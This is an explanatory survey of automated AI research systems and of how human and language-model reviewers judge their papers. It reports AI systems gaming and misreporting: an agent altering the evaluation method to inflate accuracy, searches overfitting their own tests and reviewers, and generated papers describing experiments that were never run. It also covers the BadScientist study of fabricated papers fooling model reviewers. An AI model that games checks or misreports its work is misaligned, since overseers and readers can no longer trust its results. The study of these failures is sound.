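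Submissions then grew more than fivefold, and many researchers suspected that reviewing had become more random. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, repeated the experiment as chairs of the 2021 conference. They duplicated 10% of submissions at random and gave each copy its own reviewers, area chair and senior area chair, none of whom knew that another copy existed. Of 882 duplicated papers still under review when the first reviews went out, authors withdrew 118. The committees decided on the rest as follows:

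| | Second committee accepts | Second committee rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **First committee accepts** | 99 | 107 |
| **First committee rejects** | 96 | 462 |

The two committees disagreed on 203 of the 882 papers (23%). Two committees accepting papers at random at the same rate would have disagreed on 35%. Reviewing was no less consistent than in 2014, but if the conference had repeated the process, about half of the list of accepted papers would still have changed. The committees agreed least on which papers to select for special presentation. One picked 29 and the other picked 25, and only three papers were on both lists.

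Beygelzimer and colleagues asked the area chairs why they had disagreed, and received responses about 99 of the papers. In 48% of the responses, the chair called the paper borderline. In 45%, the chair stood by the original decision, and in only 7%, the chair thought the other committee had been right. Some disagreements had a more serious cause, such as an incorrect proof or closely related earlier work that only one committee noticed.

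Yamada and colleagues used these counts to calculate the second committee's error rates, treating the first committee's decisions as correct. The second committee accepted 99 of the 206 papers that the first had accepted, which gives a false negative rate of 0.52. It also accepted 96 of the 558 that the first had rejected, which gives a false positive rate of 0.17.

### Why the comparison is inexact

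The people and the program judged different papers from different conferences. Yamada and colleagues acknowledge this but say they had no alternative, because ICLR is the only major machine learning conference that releases all its decisions and NeurIPS 2021 is the only modern experiment of its kind.

The NeurIPS figures may also understate how well people agree. Some authors put more effort into answering the reviews of whichever copy had the better scores, and for 50 papers they commented only on that copy. This could have made the two committees disagree more. Yamada and colleagues also leave out the 118 withdrawn papers, many of which were probably easy rejections. Counting them as agreed rejections would raise the human committee's ordinary accuracy from 73% to 77%, though its balanced accuracy would barely change.

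Agreement with a committee is an imperfect measure of a reviewer's judgment because each committee's decision depends partly on chance and taste. Both lower the agreement between two committees, so a reviewer who could assess quality perfectly should agree with a committee more often than a second, equally erratic committee does. The program's balanced accuracy of 0.66 is therefore not necessarily the highest achievable.

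Predicting acceptance decisions also does not show that the program reaches its own decisions for good reasons. Accepted papers tend to differ from rejected ones in ways that have little to do with correctness, such as clearer writing and more experiments. A program that recognised only these signs might still predict decisions moderately well. Polish may even be a fair sign of competence in papers by people, who usually did run their experiments. It is a weaker sign in generated papers, because a language model can produce polish without competence.

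### What an acceptance is worth

Suppose an automated system writes 1,000 papers, an ICLR committee would accept 5% of them, and the Automated Reviewer makes errors at its 2025 rates.

- Of the 50 deserving papers, it accepts 83%, or about 42.
- Of the other 950, it accepts 52%, or 494.

The reviewer accepts about 536 of the 1,000 papers, but only 42 of those, or about 8%, deserve it. Any given paper had a 5% chance of being good enough before the review, so an acceptance adds very little information. A rejection is more informative, because only about 8 of the 464 rejected papers, less than 2%, deserved acceptance. The reviewer would therefore be more useful for discarding weak papers than for identifying strong ones.

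A reviewer with the NeurIPS committees' error rates would accept fewer papers, about 186, of which 13% would deserve acceptance. Even good judges accept mostly weak papers when almost everything they see is weak. If 30% of the papers deserved acceptance, about 41% of those the Automated Reviewer accepted would deserve it.

All of this assumes that error rates measured on human papers also apply to generated ones. They may not, because the false positive rate depends on what the undeserving papers are like. In the results Yamada and colleagues report, none of the 2024 system's papers scored above 5, the grade for a borderline acceptance, so the reviewer almost certainly accepted fewer than half of them. A system that writes convincing papers with hidden faults could push the rate well above 0.52. The 8% therefore illustrates the arithmetic and is not an estimate for any real system.

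The ICLR workshop trial included only three papers, so it provides little evidence of the Automated Reviewer's accuracy on generated work. With its standard prompt, the Automated Reviewer rated all three below the bar for a main conference. After Yamada and colleagues adjusted the prompt to a workshop's standard, it rated one above the bar, the same paper that the human reviewers scored above it. Picking one of the three at random would have had a one-in-three chance of matching the human reviewers.

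### Do newer models and longer searches write better papers?

Yamada and colleagues used the reviewer to support their claims that the AI Scientist's papers improve when a better model writes them and when the system can run more experiments. For the first claim, they tested 11 models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and found that the average score rose with the model's release date (p < 0.00001). With recent models, the average approached the borderline for a workshop.

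In a July 2026 post, the Vector Institute, a Toronto research centre with which three of the developers are affiliated, said the two findings together suggested "a scaling law for scientific quality". There is little data to support such a law. In the comparison of models, each point averages six papers for the template-free system (two drafts for each of three ideas) and three papers for the template-based system.

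The test of longer searches used one model, Claude Sonnet 4, and budgets of 4, 8, 16 and 32 experiments, split equally between the main experiments and the ablations. To keep the comparison fair, Yamada and colleagues ran the main experiments once and simulated the smaller budgets by letting the system use only the first few. The system again wrote six papers from three ideas at each budget. They ran the reviewer five times on each paper and calculated the error bars from all 30 scores. These scores are not independent, because each paper received five of them and each idea led to two papers, so the error bars probably understate how much the results would change with three other ideas.

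Even if both trends are real, they are trends in scores. The first shows that, in this scaffold, this reviewer gives higher scores to papers written by newer models. Newer models write better code, and fewer failed experiments should improve their papers. But they also write more fluently, and the reviewer sees only the written paper, so the two effects can't be separated using the scores alone. To find out whether the rate of serious errors has also fallen, someone would have to check the code and repeat the experiments for papers from each generation of models.

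Because the AI Scientist compares single runs and keeps the best, a longer search can produce a more impressive result by chance. It can also add real evidence, such as an ablation that a shorter search had no room for. Either would make the paper look stronger, and the reviewer, which doesn't see the logs, could easily reward both.

Scores are also hard to compare across versions of the reviewer. The papers that Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote from the diffusion template averaged 3.8 in the 2024 report on the AI Scientist. The 2026 paper reports an average of 2.97 for what appears to be almost the same batch.

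### Papers with no experiments behind them

Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2025) tested the worst case in *BadScientist*, where the system that writes the paper invents its results. They adapted the writing stage of the AI Scientist, removed the experiments, and had GPT-5 write complete papers from made-up data, using several strategies to make the results look persuasive. Three other OpenAI models, o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1, then reviewed each paper, and their average score decided whether it was accepted.

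Jiang and colleagues used 200 real submissions to ICLR 2025 to set the acceptance threshold, so that the panel of automated reviewers would accept about 32% of them, as the conference did. At that threshold, the panel accepted between 32% and 67% of the fabricated papers, depending on how GPT-5 had presented them, so the fabricated papers did at least as well as the real submissions. At a slightly lower threshold, the highest acceptance rate was 82%.

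At least one of the three reviewers raised an integrity concern about 31% to 52% of the fabricated papers, but the concern often had no effect on the score. Of the papers that o3 flagged, it still gave 26% to 52% a score high enough for acceptance.

Explicitly asking the models to look for fabrication did not solve the problem. On a mix of 50 real and 50 fabricated papers, the share that drew a concern rose from 57% to 86%, but the share the panel accepted also rose, from 28% to 44%. When the models classified the papers as supported or suspect, their accuracy ranged from 45% to 67%, compared with 50% for guessing. o3 was the most accurate, but it also raised false alarms about 45% of the real papers. o4-mini, the model behind the Automated Reviewer, did slightly worse than guessing.

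These results do not transfer directly to the Automated Reviewer, which combines five reviews and a meta-review, and newer models may well do better. The study also did not compare the models with human reviewers. People who read only the text might have accepted many of the same papers, since careful fabrication leaves few traces in it. Jiang and colleagues recommend that a paper with an integrity concern not be accepted unless a senior reviewer overrides the concern, and that publishers verify where the data came from. Verifying the data's origin would address the cause more directly, because reviewers could then check something other than the prose.

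### Judging proposals before the work is done

An automated system also has to decide which ideas to pursue, before there are any results to review. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models can make such choices in AI safety, the study of how to prevent harm from AI systems. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 research proposals, and ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers read each proposal. They scored it alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

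Researchers found it hard to judge which of two proposals was better. Before any discussion, one researcher's preference matched that of others only 53% of the time, about what guessing would give. Baig and colleagues therefore kept only the 92 pairs for which one researcher, after discussion, was strongly confident and gave scores at least two points apart. They estimate that other researchers agree with the preferred choice in 77% of these pairs.

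The best of the 19 models tested, Claude Fable 5, agreed in 60% of pairs. The others ranged down to 41%, and nearly all of them were too close to 50% to distinguish from guessing, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, two of the strongest models on general tests of agents. With so few pairs, each model's result has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so the exact ranking means little.

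Some of the errors had identifiable causes. Swapping the order of two proposals could change a model's stated probability by up to 25 points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. On the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, where this bias mattered less, Fable 5 reached 69%. It also improved with more reasoning, from 48% at the lowest setting to 60% at the highest.

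A reader of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong objected that neither the researchers nor the models had enough time to form a considered opinion. The researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and the models wrote little and could not search the web. The objection is reasonable, and more time might raise both figures.

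## Systems that check their own work, and what their developers measured

The text of a paper can hide faulty experiments, so later research systems check the work earlier, while the code, logs and results are at hand. *The Agentic Scientist* (Lange, Grillotti and colleagues, 2026) describes Sakana AI's third system, which coordinates coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex and checks their work against written criteria. *ScientistTwo* (Nam, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google system that starts from a published paper and tries to beat its results. In both systems, most of the checkers are language models.

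### Separate data for the search and the final test

A run of the Agentic Scientist begins with a task specification, which includes a starting program, a description of what each new program must look like, and a search evaluator that scores every new program during the search. The specification can also include a final evaluator, which tests only the program that the search selects.

Researchers can write the specification themselves or give a short brief to a group of agents. One agent designs the experiment, another reviews and repairs the design, and a third writes the programs. The scaffold runs short tests of the two evaluators. A model then judges whether the programs match the scientific aim and whether the evaluators are independent and use different data.

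A separate final test keeps the system from reporting the same scores it used to choose its program, which the template-free AI Scientist could do. In a study of learned optimisers, which are small networks, Claude Opus 5 found an optimiser that did better during development but stayed near chance on a dataset held back until the end. The Automated Reviewer gave no other paper on that task a higher score than the one reporting this result.

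Agents can draft simple tasks, such as packing circles into a space, but Lange and colleagues report that agents may fail to draft larger ones. People prepared all five tasks in the main comparison by hand, so they still did much of the experimental design.

### Contracts and rubrics

The search runs in cycles, often with several workers in parallel. In each cycle, an ideation agent first reads the earlier results and writes a contract containing a falsifiable hypothesis, an ordered plan and a rubric of conditions the experiment must meet. This agent may not run experiments or change code. An execution agent then writes and tests programs under the contract and collects evidence for each condition. Because the hypothesis is recorded beforehand, the system has less room to reinterpret a failed idea as a different one that succeeded.

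In the earlier penalty-term example, a rubric could have required equal training time for the new method and the baseline, but only if its author had anticipated the problem.

An attempt completes its contract when it meets every condition in the rubric. But the system can carry forward a program that doesn't meet them all, because a program becomes the worker's best if it passes the evaluator's correctness check and gets a higher score.

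Lange and colleagues found a more serious gap in the checks when the system worked on training a language model to solve mathematics problems. In two of three runs with the model Kimi K3, the agent changed the evaluation method. For example, it took a majority vote over several answers to each question, while the baseline was given one attempt. This raised the reported accuracy without improving the training. The stated goal was a better training algorithm, but the task description included no requirement to keep the evaluation fixed. Neither the evaluator nor the rubrics flagged these programs, and the researchers found the changes in a later manual audit.

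PaperClaw uses a related design. It sets a threshold for each hypothesis in advance, as it does for its main result, and may not loosen that threshold later. It proposes follow-up hypotheses only after an experiment has supported the first one. There is little evidence so far that this design improves the research. Ye and colleagues had Claude score example papers from each system's public code page. PaperClaw's papers, which were written with human guidance, averaged 7.0 out of 10, and the AI Scientist's averaged 4.8.

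### From results to claims

After the search, an agent in the Agentic Scientist compares the winning program's code with the starting program's and proposes further baselines and ablations. Another agent rejects any ablation that would change more than one thing. The system can repeat each version with several seeds, so its comparisons don't have to rely on a single run.

A writing agent then drafts the paper and a claim-to-source map, which links each claim to the files that support it. If the paper gives an accuracy of 98%, the map has to point to the results that contain that figure. Ordinary programs check that the links are in place and that the document compiles. A separate audit agent, working from a read-only copy of the files, looks for numbers, comparisons or conclusions that go beyond the evidence, and the writing agent must then correct the draft. Every quantitative claim has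 to come from the stored outputs, whereas the 2025 system wrote from summaries of its experiments.

A correct map shows that a number came from an experiment, but it does not show that the experiment was fair or the idea new. The system does less than its predecessors to check novelty because it has no explicit literature search until it writes the paper, although its agents often search the web without being told to.

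### The ALIFE 2026 paper

Only one paper made with the Agentic Scientist has gone through outside peer review, and people played a large part in producing it. The researchers used a development version of the system to study error diffusion, a way of training neural networks without backpropagation. Backpropagation, the usual method, works backwards through the network to calculate how each weight contributed to the error. Error diffusion instead sends all neurons a shared error signal and adjusts each weight according to the activity of the neurons it connects.

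People chose the topic, the baseline, the benchmarks and the first rubrics. The system worked out how to extend the method from two classes to many and found several ways to stabilise training. The resulting networks correctly classified 96.7% of handwritten digits and 61.7% of images in CIFAR-10, a harder dataset of small photographs. The researchers then moved the method to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, and the system adapted it to the new setting.

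A test with three versions of the rubric showed that its wording mattered. Under a loose rubric that did not forbid backpropagation, the system failed to implement error diffusion but still reached 96.9% on the digits, so accuracy alone would not have revealed the failure. With an explicit ban, it implemented the method correctly and reached 97.6%. Under a stricter version that also prescribed the form of the updates, the system reached 97.1% and searched a narrower family of methods.

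Before submission, the researchers checked the code, the results and every reference. They added statistical analyses and changed the draft's claim that the new method "significantly exceeds" backpropagation on reinforcement learning tasks to say that it performs on par. They removed citations that did not support the text and added the original work on error diffusion, which the draft had omitted. In all, they inserted about 660 words, 17.5% of the draft's length, and deleted about 400.

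ALIFE, a conference on artificial life, accepted the paper as a talk after its three reviewers recommended a strong accept, a weak accept and a weak reject. The researchers then added about 1,300 more words in response to the reviews. The acceptance shows that the system can contribute to a publishable paper when specialists choose the question and correct the draft, but it is weak evidence of what the system would have submitted alone.

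### What the Agentic Scientist found in its own runs

In the other case studies, people set the task and the system did the rest. One concerned evolution strategies, which solve a problem by trying a population of random candidates, seeing which do best and drawing the next population closer to them. CMA-ES, a standard strategy from 2001, also learns in which directions to spread its candidates. The system's task was to improve a program that trains a neural network to act as such a strategy. The network trained on synthetic problems, and the search scored it on one simulated robot, a four-legged "Ant":

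score = (candidate − starting program) / (CMA-ES − starting program)

Each term is the best result so far, averaged over the whole run. A score above 1 means the candidate did better than CMA-ES. The program that Claude Opus 5 produced keeps a simplified CMA-ES and adds small networks that scale parts of its updates by a factor between ½ and 2. The networks have 364 learned values in total.

After the search, the researchers tested this strategy on seven robot tasks that were not used in the search, with 16 seeds per task. The table gives the mean final result, where higher is better, and its standard error.

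| Task | CMA-ES | Learned strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Reacher | −17.0 ± 0.9 | −9.2 ± 0.4 |
| Humanoid | 4,369 ± 106 | 4,683 ± 187 |
| Walker2d | 1,700 ± 43 | 1,770 ± 43 |
| Fetch | 9.89 ± 0.11 | 9.90 ± 0.13 |
| UR5e | 16.20 ± 0.23 | 16.04 ± 0.18 |
| HalfCheetah | 3,705 ± 20 | 3,449 ± 112 |
| Hopper | 1,464 ± 36 | 861 ± 40 |

Lange and colleagues say the learned strategy matches or exceeds CMA-ES on five of the seven tasks. Its mean is higher on four, and on UR5e it is lower by less than the margin of error. Only the gain on Reacher is clearly larger than the noise, while on Hopper it scored 41% lower. Overall, the learned strategy seems about as good as CMA-ES, with different strengths. The search had also begun to fit the strategy to its own test. The program includes a mechanism that cannot activate in the short training runs, so it could only have improved results on the longer Ant task.

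For another study, the system received the source text and code of Doc-to-LoRA, a 2026 paper by some of the same researchers. Doc-to-LoRA trains a network, called a hypernetwork, to read a document and produce an adapter, a small set of extra weights that lets a language model answer questions about the document without rereading it. For a long document, Doc-to-LoRA makes one adapter per chunk and merges them, which can cause facts from different chunks to interfere with each other. In the test, one to four named numbers were hidden in a text of up to 65,536 tokens, and the model was asked for one of them.

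The system had 40 cycles. In the run with Claude, it redesigned the hypernetwork, changed the training and tried other ways of merging, but none of these brought accuracy above 51.7%. When it let the question determine which chunk's adapter dominated, accuracy rose to 90.8%, and two further changes raised it to 98.0%. The generated paper concludes that the difficulty lay in choosing the right adapter.

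That diagnosis fits the results, but the improvement is less general than it appears from the figures. The original method merges its adapters before the question is available, which is a harder problem. One of the later changes also splits the text at the separators the test generator uses, and ordinary documents may have no such boundaries. Lange and colleagues say the mechanisms need testing beyond this synthetic task.

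They conclude from their experiments that reliability depends on how the agents are coordinated as well as on the underlying model. The evidence for the model is stronger. In 70 runs across five tasks, newer models tended to get higher scores from the Automated Reviewer, while the choice of coding tool made no consistent difference. Workers that shared their findings progressed faster than isolated ones, but their final scores did not differ significantly. Apart from the test of rubric wording, these comparisons kept the contracts and audits in place, so they do not measure how many errors those checks prevent.

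### How ScientistTwo works

ScientistTwo repeats one pattern throughout a study. An agent generates a candidate, such as an idea, a program or a draft. A critic accepts it, rejects it or returns it with comments, and a refiner revises it, up to a fixed number of rounds. The study proceeds as follows:

1. The system lists the limitations of a published method and proposes ideas to overcome them. It ranks the ideas by novelty, with only two papers from a web search for comparison.
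2. It reproduces the published method on part of the benchmark and tests its ideas there. Ideas that win move on to the full benchmark.
3. It develops new ideas from the successes and failures, in up to four rounds of two candidates each.
4. It runs ablations on the best idea and may revise the method in response.
5. It writes a draft, which an automated reviewer called ScholarPeer criticises. Another agent runs extra experiments to answer the criticism, and a final reviewer can send the idea itself back for revision.

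The ablations sometimes led the system to reject an apparent success. In one study of medical time series, the system's new method beat the published one on five of six measures. The critic traced the gain to general training techniques, including label smoothing, and did not accept the new mechanism as a contribution.

Nam and colleagues took 107 problems from papers accepted at three leading conferences, NeurIPS 2025, ICLR 2026 and ICML 2026. ScientistTwo began each study with working code, datasets, metrics, a result to beat and a question that reviewers had found worthwhile. It had to improve an existing method, which is a narrower task than choosing a research question.

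### One paper, from the published method to the new one

One starting point was X-Mahalanobis, a NeurIPS 2025 method for detecting images unlike any a classifier was trained on. It combines information from the twelve layers of a vision network, giving more weight to layers whose values vary more. It then measures how far a new image lies from the known classes.

ScientistTwo identified five limitations, one of which was that a layer can vary a lot without helping to tell classes apart. It proposed a method with a component for each limitation and named it Procrustes-DS after two of the components: Procrustes alignment, which rotates the layers into a common frame, and Dempster–Shafer theory, a way of combining evidence.

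The ablations gave poor results for several parts of the method. The new layer weights were almost equal, so they barely distinguished between layers. Procrustes alignment improved the AUC by 0.01 percentage points. A component that adjusted the blend for each image lowered the AUC on CIFAR-10, the hardest test, from 96.8% to 88.0%. The Dempster–Shafer step was mathematically equivalent to a simple sum. The system replaced or removed all these parts but kept the method's name, which refers to two of them.

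The table shows the redesigned method's results as the system added each part of it. The false alarm rate is the share of unfamiliar images that the detector mistakes for familiar ones when it correctly recognises 95% of the familiar ones.

| Method | Average AUC | Average false alarm rate | False alarm rate on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-Mahalanobis, as published | 99.30% | 3.76% | 19.52% |
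| X-Mahalanobis, reproduced | 99.16% | 4.17% | 22.30% |
| New layer weights and distance measure | 99.07% | 4.28% | 14.94% |
| + the classifier's confidence | 99.02% | 4.48% | 12.47% |
| + a penalty for very unusual images | 99.56% | 2.17% | 12.61% |

On average across the six test datasets, the first two additions made detection slightly worse and the whole gain came with the third, although every component contributes according to the system's report on these results. On CIFAR-10, most of the gain came with the first two. The full method still reached an AUC of 99.52% with the original layer weights, so the new weights added little.

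An auditing agent re-ran the code and reproduced every figure for the new method exactly, but it did not audit the baseline. Another audit found no leakage in the code but could not rule out leakage in the design. The system had redesigned the method after seeing its results on CIFAR-10, one of the datasets in the final table. Its process did not hold back a fresh dataset, whereas the Agentic Scientist's final evaluator does. Part of the gain could therefore come from fitting the method to the datasets used to test it.

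### Gains, review scores and audits

Nam and colleagues report that ScientistTwo beat the published result on 86 of the 107 problems, by an average of 25.2% across those 86. The median gain was 7.7%, so a few very large gains account for much of the average. Counting the other 21 problems as zero gain would lower the average to about 20%. Percentages from different measures are hard to combine. For example, Procrustes-DS improved on the published method by 0.3% when measured by AUC, but by 42% when measured by false alarms. To calculate the gains, Nam and colleagues had Gemini read the papers' main results tables ten times and averaged its answers.

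They used two automated reviewers to judge the papers. ScholarPeer had also guided the revisions, while the Stanford Agentic Reviewer had played no part in the system's development. On the 49 successful problems from ICML, the average scores out of 10 and acceptance rates changed as follows:

| Papers | ScholarPeer | Stanford Agentic Reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| First draft | 5.2, accepts 47% | 5.6, accepts 49% |
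| After one round of revision | 6.9, accepts 80% | 5.8, accepts 73% |
| After two rounds | 7.6, accepts 94% | 5.7, accepts 69% |
| The 64 human papers that set the problems | 6.9, accepts 80% | 6.1, accepts 97% |

The first round raised both reviewers' ratings. The second raised only ScholarPeer's, which suggests that the system was by then fitting its papers to that reviewer. ScholarPeer rated the generated papers above the human ones, while the independent reviewer did the opposite. The ICML papers were a demanding comparison because the conference had selected them as spotlights, a distinction for its better papers. On the NeurIPS problems, the Stanford reviewer gave the human papers 5.5 and the generated ones 5.6.

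Nine experienced human reviewers also assessed 33 of the papers. On a five-point scale where 3 meant equal to a human-written paper, they gave an overall average of 3.0. They preferred ScientistTwo's choice of baselines and benchmarks (3.5) and slightly preferred the human papers' methods (2.9).

The integrity checks come from an automated audit for AI-generated papers, introduced in *Science One Framework* by Meng and Pfister (2026), who both also worked on ScientistTwo. The audit checks whether re-running the code reproduces the scores, whether the code follows the task's rules, whether the references exist, and whether the paper describes the code correctly. *ScientistOne* (Meng and colleagues, 2026) found that as few as 42% of an earlier system's papers had scores that held up, and that between 20% and 80% described their code correctly.

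Without its repair agents, ScientistTwo produced 50 papers from the ICML problems. All their scores were reproducible, but one program broke the rules, 19 of 1,840 references did not exist, and 11 papers misdescribed their code. With the repair agents, the system discarded the offending program, and the remaining 49 papers passed every check. These are real corrections, but the perfect score is less surprising because the repair agents looked for the same faults as the audit. The audit also doesn't check for some of the most common errors in machine learning, such as a poorly tuned baseline or a method chosen based on its test results.

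### Producing papers in volume

ScientistTwo took about two and a half days and $3,765 per paper, roughly 150 times the cost of one pass of the 2025 AI Scientist. Most of the time went to testing and refining ideas and to the simulated reviews.

The company Analemma built FARS to cover many topics at once. *FARS* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that the first public run, which used separate agents for ideas, planning, experiments and writing, produced 166 complete papers on 67 AI topics. An engineer's blog post, *How Is FARS, The Fully Automated Research System?*, gives the advertised cost as about $1,000 per paper, which would put the whole run at around $166,000. Structured reviews of 140 of the papers found both strengths and recurring failures. Tang and colleagues kept the proposals, code, logs and results, so other researchers can examine a large body of output instead of a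 few examples chosen by the developers.

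## Generated papers under blind human peer review

Yamada and colleagues submitted three papers generated by the template-free AI Scientist to an ICLR 2025 workshop, where human reviewers assessed them alongside papers written by people. They later published the papers with reviews and their own criticism of the text and code, so readers can see what the reviewers noticed and what they missed. In contrast, Google and Sakana AI got most of the review scores for their newest research systems from language models.

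### The ICLR workshop experiment

The ICLR leadership and the organisers of the workshop "I Can't Believe It's Not Better" agreed to the experiment. Because the reviewers were study participants, the developers also obtained approval from the University of British Columbia's research ethics board. Reviewers knew that a few submissions came from an AI system but not which ones, and they could decline to review any paper that might be generated.

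*The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* (Sakana AI, 2025) explains that the company and the workshop organisers agreed on three papers to avoid overburdening the reviewers. The three made up about 7% of the 43 papers the workshop reviewed. The developers had also committed to withdrawing all three after the review, whatever the scores. They did not want to set a precedent for publishing fully automated research before researchers had agreed how authors should disclose it and how reviewers should judge it.

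The system received the workshop's theme, which was the limits of neural networks in practice, and produced the ideas, experiments and text. People filtered its outputs at each stage. They screened for faulty code and broken citations, and checked that the ideas looked feasible for current models, that no figures were repeated and that the drafts kept to the four pages the workshop expected. They submitted the three drafts they thought best, with some regard for variety.

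On the workshop's scale, 6 means marginally above the acceptance threshold and 3 means a clear rejection. The developers also scored each paper out of 10 themselves, once by workshop standards and once by main conference standards.

| Paper | Workshop reviewers | Average | Developers, workshop standard | Developers, conference standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compositional regularization | 6, 7, 6 | 6.33 | 5 | 4 |
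| Label noise and calibration | 3, 3 | 3.00 | 3 | 2 |
| Pest detection | 3, 7, 4 | 4.67 | 3 | 2 |

The best paper ranked in the top 45% of submissions, and Sakana AI later said it had scored higher than 55% of the human-written papers. Its average score was above the workshop's usual acceptance threshold, but the organisers never made a formal decision because the developers withdrew it. The organisers said they would very likely have accepted it. Sakana AI acknowledged that the organisers could in theory have overruled the reviewers, so calling the paper "accepted" is a slight overstatement.

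### The idea behind "Compositional Regularization"

The successful paper, "Compositional Regularization: Unexpected Obstacles in Enhancing Neural Network Generalization", deals with compositional generalisation, the ability to handle new combinations of familiar parts. A child who can work out 3 + 4 and 7 × 2 can usually work out 3 × 4, but neural networks often handle such recombinations poorly.

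The system proposed a penalty term for a type of network called an LSTM. An LSTM reads a sequence one symbol at a time and carries a summary of what it has read, called the hidden state, from each step to the next. The hypothesis was that discouraging large jumps between successive hidden states would lead the network to build up its answer from parts. In the paper, the system gave this formula:

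total loss = error in the answers + λ × average of ‖h(t+1) − h(t)‖²

Here h(t) is the hidden state after symbol t, and λ again sets the strength of the penalty.

The system originally proposed to test the idea on two standard benchmarks for compositional generalisation, on translation, and on turning questions into formal queries. The finished study used only short arithmetic expressions that the system generated itself, 1,000 for training and 200 for testing. An answer counted as correct if it came within 0.5 of the true value.

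Without the penalty, the network answered about 84% of the test questions correctly. A stronger penalty reduced the jumps but did not raise accuracy, and sometimes lowered it. A wider choice of operators also made the task harder, with or without the penalty. The system reported a negative result and suggested that the penalty may conflict with the main training goal of answering correctly.

### What the reviewers could not see

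Yamada and colleagues compared the paper with its code and found that the experiment applied the penalty to the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each symbol before the LSTM processes it, instead of to the hidden states. The penalty therefore pushed a digit and the operator next to it towards the same representation. It is hard to see why this would help a network combine parts, and it might make the symbols harder to tell apart. The reviewer who gave the paper 7 liked the idea of "squeezing" the hidden state, although the experiment did not do this.

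More seriously, the system wrote that the test expressions did not appear in the training set, but its code drew both sets at random from the same small pool and never removed duplicates. The developers regenerated the data ten times, using addition, multiplication and the digits 1 to 9, and found that about 57% of the test set overlapped with the training set.

The real overlap was probably much higher. Those settings allow only 9 × 9 × 2 = 162 different expressions. The chance that 1,000 random draws miss a particular one is (161/162)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.2%, so almost every test question would also have been a training question. The 57% figure results from counting each repeated test expression only once. A test set of 200 random draws contains about 115 distinct expressions, or 57% of 200.

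The experiment therefore mainly measured how well the network remembered sums it had already seen. It could not show whether the penalty helps with new combinations, which was the question. The negative conclusion may still be true, but this experiment provides almost no evidence for it.

The system also misread one of its own graphs. It wrote that little changed when it added attention, a mechanism that lets a network weigh all the symbols in a sequence against one another, but the graph showed accuracy rising to 100%. When the developers repeated the test with the numbers 10 to 19, accuracy fell to 56% with attention and to zero without it. They concluded that the original task had been too easy.

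Smaller errors included crediting the LSTM to a 2016 textbook instead of the 1997 paper that introduced it, and listing penalty strengths of 0.3 and 0.7 that the code had not used.

The workshop reviewers noted that the paper gave no clear reason why the penalty should work, which the developers also considered its most important weakness. They also asked for tests on other types of networks and tasks. But neither of the two reviews that Yamada and colleagues reprint mentions the overlap between the datasets or the contradiction about attention. One of these reviewers, who gave the paper a score of 6, selected a confidence rating meaning that they had quite likely not understood central parts of it.

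### Why the other two papers failed

The label noise paper was about how wrong labels in the training data affect calibration, the match between a network's stated confidence and how often it is right. The system wrote that temperature scaling, a standard correction for overconfidence, had brought only limited improvement. Its code defined temperature scaling but never used it, so no experiment supported this finding. The developers think the writing model reported the test as done because its input included the plans and the code. The system also gave a calibration error of 0.35 when its graph showed about 0.24, and reported 100 passes through the training data when the code made 20 or 30. One reviewer described the paper as unfinished, with question marks where citations should have been.

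For the pest detection paper, people had downloaded a set of crop photographs and cut it to a tenth of its size to save time, but the system reported using all 25,126 images. The system also claimed to have studied "multi-dataset training" on satellite, medical and other images, but it had trained a separate network on each dataset. An earlier version of the code was meant to train one network on several datasets, but it failed to run, and the system used a simpler version that worked.

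One reviewer scored the paper 3 and found the term "multi-dataset training" unclear. Another scored it 7 and credited it with an analysis of multi-dataset training. The NeurIPS experiments with two committees showed that such disagreement is common, but it does mean that one favourable review is poor evidence that an experiment happened as described.

Both rejected papers had broken citations, and the label noise paper repeated several figures, although the developers had intended to screen for these faults. The developers picked the label noise paper from seven drafts and the pest paper from six, so drafts without such faults were probably scarce.

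### Carl

Autoscience Institute, a Californian startup, made a rival claim to the first peer-reviewed paper by an AI system. In March 2025, AI News' *Autoscience Carl* (2025) reported that ICLR had accepted papers by the company's system, Carl, in its Tiny Papers track. Buntz's *Startup Autoscience says its AI agent Carl just wrote the first academically...* (2025) reported that by late April, workshops had accepted three of Carl's four submissions, and an ICLR workshop had also accepted a full-length paper. That paper describes a small classifier that reads a language model's internal values for the first tokens and predicts whether the model will refuse a request. It reports an accuracy of 93.1%. Autoscience said that people had edited only the citations and formatting.

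Autoscience argued that its results were stronger than Sakana AI's because a larger share of its papers were accepted, the papers went through a meta-review, and the workshops did not specialise in negative results. Yamada and colleagues replied that people had written the related-work sections of Carl's papers and edited other parts, and that the Tiny Papers track had much lower standards than an ordinary workshop. They added that the reviewers of each Carl paper had, on average, recommended rejection.

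These objections concern Carl's earlier papers, not the full-length one. The earlier papers were formally accepted despite low scores, while the AI Scientist's paper scored higher but received no formal decision. Humans did not edit the AI Scientist's text, which makes it the better test of what a system can do alone.

### Zochi at a main conference

Intology announced in *Zochi Publishes a Paper* that its system, Zochi, had a paper in the main programme of the 2025 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), a leading conference on language technology. ACL (2025) accepted 1,700 of more than 8,300 submissions for that programme, or about 20%. The standard for acceptance was much higher than at any of the workshops. Zochi's paper received a 4 in the meta-review, which Intology says put it in the top 8.2% of submissions.

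People also contributed more to Zochi's work. They asked it to find new ways of getting language models to break their safety rules. Intology says the system then chose a direction within that general area, ran all the experiments and wrote the text. Staff made the figures and corrected small errors in writing and formatting. Before submission, they held several rounds of internal review and checked all the results and code. They wrote the replies to the reviewers without using Zochi.

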